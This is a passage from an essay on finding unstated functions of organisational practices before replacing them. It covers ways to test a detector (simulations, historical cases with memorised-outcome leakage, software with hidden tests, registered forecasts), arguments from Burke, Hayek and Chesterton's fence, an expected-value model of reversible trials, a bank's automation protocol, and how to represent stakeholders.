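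Language models could play the inhabitants, but this creates further problems. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) used 268 configurations of a game about contributing to a common fund to examine how much conclusions about a rule depend on its wording and its position in the instructions. Consistent conclusions would show that the simulation is stable, but not that it is accurate. The model might also have learned from sociology books that ceremonies unite groups, and a simulated villager might say so in the first interview. The function would then not be latent, so the builders should conduct their own interviews with the villagers before the test.

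### Historical decisions and memorised outcomes

The search could also be tested on past replacements, which avoid the artificiality of a simulation. The ground truth would come from later research with a good comparison, such as the study that compared Chinese counties more and less suitable for sparrows. The cases would come from a list chosen without regard to results, such as every project one development bank approved in 1975. An archivist would collect only documents from before each decision. The detector would use them to predict what the replacement would destroy, and judges who had not seen its predictions would decide from later studies what was lost. Projects for which careful follow-up found no such loss would serve as controls. The baselines would be the overall rate of loss and the predictions of experienced people who do not know the cases.

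The main threat to the test is that the model may already know the outcome. A language model given documents from 1971 about Balinese rice has probably read what happened next. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore later events does not work, because models cannot reliably identify which parts of their knowledge come from after a given date. Its remedy is to split a model's reasoning into claims and trace each one to a date, which could also help people testing a detector find where later knowledge leaked in.

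Even a faint memory can inflate a score considerably. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model the effect as

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome,

where w is how far memory pulls the forecast towards what happened. Suppose a model would honestly give a 40 percent chance that a project will cause pest outbreaks, and it does cause them. The squared error is 0.36. If w is 0.5, the forecast rises to 70 percent and the error falls to 0.09. The model has extracted half of the leaked information but gained three quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer. In general, the gain is the honest error times w(2 − w).

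The formula implies that remembering the outcome helps a model most when its forecast without that memory would have been badly wrong and its training covered the outcome well. Famous unintended consequences meet both conditions, so Bali and the sparrow campaign would be among the worst test cases.

To test their account, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same documents about forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. Among questions with 64 documents each, including the outcomes improved the Brier score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula overestimated the gain on the very hardest questions, where the model made less use of its training documents.

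Researchers often look for memorisation by checking whether a model does better on events from before its training data ends than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can mislead. They tested five leading models only on questions whose answers emerged after the models' training ended, and four still did significantly better on the older questions. Those models could not have memorised the answers, but they had more information about the period close to the end of their training. Separating memorisation from this advantage requires an outside reference, such as a comparable model that was not trained on the outcomes. No current model can serve as that reference for a decision made in 1971, and a model trained only on older text would differ from current ones in too many other ways.

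Examiners can reduce the problem by choosing or altering the cases:

- **Disguised cases** change the names, places and dates. Zhang and Stadie expect rewriting to weaken the pull of memory, though a model might still recognise rice terraces run by water temples. A stronger version also changes a fact on which the function depends. If the pests in the altered documents cannot move between fields, a detector that still predicts outbreaks after farmers stop planting together is probably remembering Bali, or guessing.
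- **Obscure cases** leave little to remember, but fewer researchers have studied them, so the ground truth is weaker.
- **Recent cases** come from after a model's training ended. Developers' stated cutoff dates are only approximate, so examiners should leave a margin of several months. Slow losses, such as a decline in training, may not have appeared yet.

Later information can leak in through search results as well as through the model's memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a search for "wuhan", with results restricted to before December 2018, gave prominent results about its Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. The detector should therefore work from a fixed set of documents instead of a live search engine.

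The choice of cases can also reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues found that simple classifiers could correctly answer over 80 percent of one set of questions, which researchers had generated from news reports after the events, because the questions contained shortcuts. A collection of cases about lost functions would have a similar flaw if every case had ended badly. Starting from a complete list of one bank's projects prevents this, because a project's inclusion is then no evidence that anything went wrong.

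### Software with withheld tests

Software gives examiners more control, because they can run the old program as often as they like. They would first write a test for each implicit rule and keep the tests hidden. They would also plant new rules, along with an equal number of lines that do nothing, such as a setting that no other code reads. They would confirm which lines matter by deleting each one and running the old program. The detector would then list the rules with probabilities, and a coding agent would write two new programs, one using the list and one without it. Running the hidden tests on both would show whether the list helped preserve the rules.

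This separation matters because Ahmed and Galib's system found most of the rules in the programs it was given but preserved far fewer. An incomplete answer key can also cause correct answers to be counted as errors. For the order-validation program, the system listed 25 rules, including all 12 in the key. The other 13 reduced its precision to 48 percent, although the person checking them thought they were plausible rules that the key had left out. Examiners should test disputed rules on the old program before counting them as false alarms.

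The hidden tests also have to create situations in which a rule matters. Quan and colleagues exposed violations of 89 rules in one set of customer-service agents when they used strategies to steer the simulated customers' conversations, but violations of only six rules without those strategies. A hidden test that follows only the easiest path could similarly pass a program that has lost most of its rules.

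The baselines would be a single request to a language model and a mechanical line-by-line translation. The translation keeps useless lines too, so the controls are needed to show that a detector can do better. Language models may have the same weakness. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) benchmarks their tendency to leave code in place when a user has asked them to delete it. Its builders started from 79,074 edits in popular projects that only removed lines. Edits like these could supply realistic controls, provided the examiners confirmed that the deleted code did nothing, since programmers also delete features that work.

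The main threat to validity is that good results on software would be weak evidence about ceremonies, because every implicit rule leaves some trace in the code, while the function of a ceremony may not appear in any document. Examiners should also use private or newly written programs, since a model may have seen public code and its later corrections.

### Forecasts registered before real replacements

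According to Paleka and colleagues, the gold standard is to forecast events that have not happened yet and then wait for the outcomes. A detector could make such forecasts about replacements that organisations already plan to make. Nobody could have memorised the results, and the practices would be real.

Suppose a company plans to replace a paper form in 90 offices. The detector predicts that handovers between departments will get worse, and an independent body records and dates the prediction. The company then randomly assigns the offices to three groups of 30 and counts missed handovers for a year.

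| Group | Missed handovers per office per month |
|---|---|
| Keeps the paper form for now | 10 |
| Gets the digital form, and nobody sees the prediction | 16 |
| Gets the digital form with changes that the detector suggests | 12 |

The difference between the first two groups is the ground truth: removing the form caused six more missed handovers a month. In the third group, the advice prevented four of the six. The prediction is kept secret in the second group because managers who read it might protect the handovers and make a correct prediction look wrong. As a control, some offices could receive a new paper form that differs only in colour.

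The most important baseline is the staff's own predictions, since a detector that predicts less accurately than they do is not worth using. A simpler baseline is the usual rate of harm from such replacements.

The main threat to validity is that examiners can score only the losses they measure. If the form also helped new employees learn who does what, examiners who counted only handovers would miss that loss and might record a correct prediction of it as a false alarm. They should therefore collect a broad baseline before the change, as the researchers in Karnataka did with villagers' relationships, and follow some offices for several years.

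The 90 offices also count as only one replacement. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can reach the top of a ranking by gambling on one event that decides many questions. If one software fault makes the digital form work badly everywhere, a detector that predicted trouble in all the offices has made one correct prediction, not 60. A convincing record would need dozens of unrelated replacements, which could take years to collect.

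### When to trust a detector in a new field

Good average scores on software and simulated villages would not be enough to show that a detector will work in a hospital, because performance can vary widely between settings. In the first round of the DARPA programme, the Johns Hopkins University team found 27 percent of the causal links in the simulated international conflict but only 4 percent in the simulated city.

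Stronger evidence would come from testing the detector in several fields that its developers had not used to build or adjust it. They would state the detection and false-alarm rates they expected before seeing any results. If the detector achieved those rates in each field, its probabilities stayed calibrated, and it beat well-informed staff in registered forecasts, it would be reasonable to expect similar results in a hospital.

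The number of cases also matters. If a detector finds 8 of 10 functions, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true detection rate is about 44 to 97 percent. If it finds 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71 to 87 percent. A detector with a 10 percent false-alarm rate would still produce no false alarms on 30 controls about 4 percent of the time.

The hospital should also test the detector locally. It could pick routines whose effects its staff have already measured, add some that they have good evidence do nothing extra, and see whether the detector can distinguish the two groups without access to the staff's findings. Failure would be a strong reason not to use the detector there, while success would justify using its results to decide which practices to investigate first, starting where a mistake would be easy to reverse.

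Examiners need more evidence to trust the detector when it finds nothing. With the rates in the earlier example, a clean result lowers the probability of an unstated function from 20 percent to about 5 percent. But examiners can measure the detection rate only on functions that somebody has planted or discovered. If functions that nobody has noticed are harder to find, the true probability after a clean result is higher than 5 percent.

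## When should a practice be replaced despite a possible unstated function?

Even a good search may not settle whether a practice has an unstated function. Suppose the bed company still sees a 10 percent chance that its Thursday meeting has a valuable function nobody has identified. Keeping the meeting takes staff time every week, but the company might lose much more by abolishing it. The case for keeping the meeting depends partly on how it came to exist, but mostly on whether the company could bring it back.

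### What old practices deserve

The Irish-born British politician Edmund Burke made the classic case for deference in his 1790 attack on the French Revolution. In *Prudential Statecraft and the True Social Contract*, an extract from that attack, he argues that a state's prosperity may depend on "obscure and almost latent causes" that at first look unimportant. The effects of a reform can also take a long time to appear, so a reform that begins well may end badly. Since nobody lives long enough to learn all this from experience, Burke argues that people should use "infinite caution" in pulling down an institution that has served society tolerably for ages.

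The economist Friedrich Hayek (1960) explained in *The Constitution of Liberty* how institutions can work well without anyone fully understanding them. People try different ways of doing things and copy the ones that succeed, so a custom can embody more experience than any one person has. Hayek wanted people to keep improving their institutions, but thought they could never remake them as a whole and would have to take for granted much that they didn't understand.

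Neither argument covers every old practice. Burke defended institutions that had served "the common purposes of society", which excludes a permit that lets officials collect bribes. Hayek's argument depends on people being free to try something else. He valued customs that individuals can break if they accept some disapproval, because groups that follow different rules show which rules work better. A rule that an authority imposes on everyone at once isn't tested this way. If head office ordered the seven plants to hold the Thursday meeting, the meeting's survival there is weak evidence that it works.

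Burke praises thinkers who look for the "latent wisdom" in old prejudices, and says they "seldom fail" to find it. That remark counts against him, because we would expect the same success rate from people who can invent a use for anything, as language models often do.

### When friction holds something up

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Levels of Friction*, makes a similar case for friction, meaning the time, cost and annoyance involved in doing something. He thinks friction is bad by default but sometimes "load bearing", because it can deter harmful acts, ration something scarce, or show that a person is serious. For example, a shop can offer generous refunds because asking for one is annoying enough that most people who ask have a real complaint. If customers' AI agents could file claims without effort, the shop might have to stop offering them. Courts similarly rely on lawsuits being slow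 and expensive, and cheap AI filings could overwhelm them.

Organisations can use friction to control people without admitting it. EPIC's *Friction as Sneaky Power* describes "sneaky frictions" in technology, bureaucracy and policy that look like accidental inefficiency but steer what people do. A long benefits form might save an agency money by discouraging claims. That function serves the agency but gives claimants no reason to want the form. Similarly, the cost of a lawsuit deters people with strong cases and little money as well as people with weak cases.

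Someone who valued friction more than Mowshowitz does might require proof that an obstacle is useless before anyone removes it. That rule would protect the benefits form and the refund policy, but also the barriers to building homes and power lines that Mowshowitz wants to remove. He advises using the least wasteful friction that works. An hour on hold benefits no one, whereas a fee at least goes to someone else. The shop could ask for a small deposit with each refund claim and return it if the complaint is genuine. This functional alternative would deter false claims without wasting honest customers' time, though even a small deposit is harder for poor customers to spare.

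### The case for reform

People tend to favour existing arrangements simply because they exist. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) reviews the evidence for this status quo bias. In one study, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred to keep it and only 5.7 percent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other customers had. Of those with the less reliable service, 58.3 percent preferred to keep it and only 5.8 percent preferred the more reliable one. Some customers may have adapted to the service they had, but experiments that rule out such explanations also find the bias.

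Bostrom and Ord connect the bias with people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than forgone gains. If the bed company abolishes its meeting and something goes wrong, everyone can see the loss, but if it keeps a useless meeting for ten years, nobody sees what the staff could have done with the time.

Bostrom and Ord's remedy, which EA Forum's *The reversal test* quotes, is to consider the opposite change. A manager who thinks that halving the length of a meeting would do harm should ask whether doubling it would help. If both changes seem bad, the manager needs a reason to believe that the present length is about right. LessWrong's *Reversal test* includes their concession that defenders of the status quo can often give such a reason. Balinese farmers could have given one for the size of their temple groups, because that size balanced pests against water shortage. The test is less useful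 for a yes-or-no question, such as whether to hold a ceremony at all.

Armstrong (2016) argues in *The problem with Chesterton's Fence* that the advice about the fence also applies to the practice of removing old fences. Modern democracies have long followed this practice, with a decent record, so nobody should interfere with it without fully understanding it. Examples in the discussion below the post include wider voting rights, limits on child labour and Britain's National Health Service, which all went ahead despite warnings that they would destroy prosperity.

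Commenters replied that people had argued about these reforms at length and had not removed the old practices carelessly. Britain, for example, extended the vote in steps between 1832 and 1928. Warnings can also prevent the disasters they predict, as when programmers fixed the Y2K bug before 2000. Armstrong admits that the evidence is informal. It supports gradual reform in the face of vocal opponents better than quick removal.

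One commenter also pointed out that many of the institutions reformers attacked, such as slavery and aristocracy, had plainly served the powerful. Slavery supplied owners with cheap labour, but knowing this was no reason to keep it. As with the functions of poverty, the benefit to one group was part of the harm to another. Even Hayek did not always defend custom. In the chapter *The Common Sense of Progress*, he notes that mountain peasants who cherish their way of life owe it to earlier innovators, and that nomads probably complained about the peasants' enclosed fields.

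Jason Crawford's *Chesterton's Missing Fence* applies the same caution to restoring an abolished practice, because people had a reason for abolishing it too. But removing a practice may be easier than restoring it. One commenter observes that a person can leave a close community by renting a flat in another city, while building a new community requires many people to coordinate. A presumption in favour of an existing practice makes most sense when the practice is easy to remove and hard to restore.

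### A decision over ten years

Suppose a company can save 10 a year for ten years by replacing a practice, but there is a 10 percent chance that doing so destroys a function worth 40 a year. If the replacement is irreversible, the company saves 10 × 10 = 100 and expects to lose 0.1 × 40 × 10 = 40, so the replacement is worth 60 on average. Keeping the practice saves nothing, so a company that insisted on proof of harmlessness, and never got it, would give up that 60.

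If replacing a practice would gain 10 a year but lose a possible function worth 40 a year, replacement is worthwhile as long as the probability that the practice serves that function is below 10/40, or 25 percent. If the function could be worth 100 a year, the limit falls to 10 percent.

The company could instead try the replacement at a tenth of its sites for a year, then either extend it or restore the old practice.

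1. During the trial, the company saves 1 and has an expected loss of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, for a net gain of 0.6.
2. If the trial would reveal the loss, the company extends the replacement only when there is no function to lose. It has a 90 percent chance of saving 10 a year for nine years, which is worth 81. The total is 81.6.
3. If the trial would miss the loss, the company extends the replacement either way. The remaining nine years are worth 9 × (10 − 4) = 54, for a total of 54.6.

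| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never replace | 0 |
| Replace everywhere, irreversibly | 60 |
| Trial that reveals the loss | 81.6 |
| Trial that misses the loss, then full replacement | 54.6 |
| Replace everywhere, reversibly, with any loss visible after a year | 87 |

A trial that misses the loss is worse than no trial, because it delays the savings and the company learns nothing from it. To beat immediate replacement, the trial needs more than a 20 percent chance of revealing a real loss. It also has to avoid false alarms. If the company abandons the replacement whenever the trial indicates a loss, it loses 0.81 for each extra percentage point of false alarms, three times the 0.27 it gains from each extra point of detection.

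The last row shows that the trial is valuable because it is reversible. If the company could undo a full replacement just as easily, it would do better to replace the practice everywhere at once, collect the full savings in the first year, and restore the practice if necessary. A small trial makes sense when full replacement is hard to undo, or when even one year of the full loss would be unacceptable.

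Some losses appear only when every site changes, as when seven plants stop coordinating their orders to the same steel supplier. A trial in a tenth of the sites then causes no loss, so it gives no warning. If the company makes the change irreversible immediately afterwards, the plan is worth 1 + 54 = 55. If it keeps the old practice recoverable for one more year, and the loss appears in that year, the plan is worth 1 + 6 + 72 = 79. The company should therefore keep the old practice recoverable for at least a year after the last site has changed.

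A loss is harder to deal with when it starts at once but takes years to distinguish from ordinary variation. Each extra year reduces the value of the small trial by 8.4, so a trial that reveals the loss after three years is worth 64.8, but one that takes four years is worth only 56.4, less than replacing the practice immediately. Running the four-year trial in half the sites would raise its value to 66, since more of the company would benefit from the savings in the meantime. These figures assume that restoring the practice is free and always works. A company that lost its experienced staff during the trial might be unable to restore the practice.

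### The Santander protocol

The calculation depends on someone having thought about what the company could lose. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) propose a protocol to make companies do this before they automate a role. They work at the AI lab of the bank Santander and published the protocol in July 2026 as research, not as the bank's official policy.

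The protocol scores a role from 0 to 1 on each of four risks: losing knowledge that people can't fully write down, losing resilience when systems fail, exposure to regulation, and losing trust among customers and staff. The role then has to pass five gates in order, and the first one it fails decides the outcome.

| Gate | Condition for passing | Outcome if the role fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | At least 15% | Keep the human role |
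| Tacit knowledge | Risk below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| Resilience | Risk below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| Regulation | Risk below 0.70 | AI does the work and a human supervises |
| Trust | Risk below 0.70 | AI assists and a human decides |
| Final check on all four risks | Weighted average below 0.60 | AI does the work and a human supervises |

A role that passes every gate and the final check is fully automated, with a review every quarter. The final check catches roles with several moderate risks. A role that scored 0.65 on all four would pass every gate but fail this check.

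One of the worked roles is incident triage, in which someone decides how to respond when a company's software breaks down. Automating it would halve the cost, and it scores only 0.08 for tacit knowledge, so it passes the first two gates. But the company has no manual fallback, can tolerate only an hour of downtime, and has five automated systems that depend on the role. The resilience score is

0.35 × recovery + 0.35 × threats + 0.30 × dependence on the role.

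The published details put recovery at about 0.99 and dependence at 1, the maximum. The threats component must then be about 0.5 to give the published total of 0.82. That total is above 0.70, so the company keeps a human role that it would have automated based on a simple cost comparison. It reviews the decision each year.

The protocol's main strength is showing decision-makers neglected downsides. Two people who enter the same facts get the same result, and an auditor can later see which score decided it. The protocol also gives a warning when automation covers at least 80 percent of the working time in a whole process, since steps that are safe to automate one by one can together leave nobody able to take over. However, it gives no warning if regulation requires a human at any step, even if that person could no longer run the rest of the process.

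Little evidence supports the numbers so far. The weights come from a consensus of experts inside the lab, and the examples are stylised roles rather than real decisions with known results. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge this and are comparing the protocol with past automation decisions, but they have no results yet. They also haven't measured whether two analysts would describe the same role in the same way. They warn that a company could adjust the settings to justify a cost-cutting decision it had already made.

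The threats component of the scoring seems to work backwards. It rates a role as *less* risky to automate if the role currently catches new kinds of threat, even though automation would remove the person who catches them. If an analyst corrected an entry that wrongly said a role catches none, the role's resilience score would fall by about 0.17. A role at 0.82 would drop to 0.65 and pass the gate.

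A more basic limit is that the protocol scores only the kinds of loss its designers already knew about. It includes a role's training time and the number of tasks that depend on the role, but nothing in it would lead an analyst to discover the five-minute conversation between the buyer and the planner after the Thursday meeting. The protocol is therefore most useful after a search for unstated functions. A low score from an analyst who hasn't searched mainly shows that none of the listed risks looks large.

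### Who gets to decide

The protocol has a field for stakeholders' concerns, but what people write there doesn't affect the score. This matters because institutions tend to repair the functions that are easiest to see, are missed immediately, or matter to influential people, as Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour argue. For example, one publication flooded with AI-written pitches now accepts pitches only by phone, which restores the editors' evidence but not new reporters' practice in writing.

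Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour illustrate a hard-to-see function with an example from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who described how central heating replaced the hearth. Once people could get warmth by itself, chopping wood and gathering round the fire looked like an inefficient way to heat a room. Anyone who valued the gathering then had to explain why it mattered.

Mathematicians have been able to give such explanations publicly. In September 2026, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, questioned whether a growing supply of AI solutions would sustain the training and exchange of ideas that came from looking for solutions. Junior designers at a bed factory don't have that kind of authority, and no one outside the factory would report their views.

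Armstrong suggests that useful practices tend to have more defenders than useless ones, so those that are easy to remove are usually worth removing. This argument is reasonable when people know what they would lose and have some power. It fails for latent functions, which have no defenders because nobody has noticed them. Sönmez's minimalist reforms protect more than a consultant's brief would, because they start from the mission as an institution's designers and operators see it, but they may still overlook people who depend on the institution but had no say in it.

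There are several ways to represent these people, and each suits a different group.

| Method | Whom it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open consultation | People who know what they would lose | Organised groups or automated comments can dominate |
| Panel drawn by lot from everyone affected | People who would not come forward | Members can't describe a benefit they haven't noticed |
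| Advocate with a budget for research | Future trainees and others who can't attend | The advocate may misjudge what they value |
| Veto | Small groups facing a severe loss | It also protects people who profit from a harmful practice |
| Agreed limits that halt a trial | People whose losses someone measures | It misses everything else |

At the bed company, a panel could include a night-shift worker, a supplier and a junior designer. An advocate for future juniors could pay for a comparison between designers who attended the meeting and designers who didn't. A veto would be riskier, because if the head of production had been using the meeting to block rivals, it would let that continue. The right to demand a trial, and to stop it if reversals exceed an agreed number, would protect the others without giving anyone permanent control.

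People harmed by the existing practice need representation too. In Lesotho, a panel of cattle owners would have defended the convention against selling cattle, but their wives, who often needed the money, might have wanted it changed.

When a change is irreversible, the people it could harm need stronger rights, because an average outcome doesn't show who bears the risk. In the ten-year example, the irreversible replacement was worth 60 on average, based on a 90 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 10 percent chance of losing 300. If shareholders receive the savings and junior designers would bear the loss, the designers have no reason to accept the gamble. The company could set aside part of the savings to compensate them. If no payment could make up for the loss, the people who might suffer it should have to agree before the company goes ahead.
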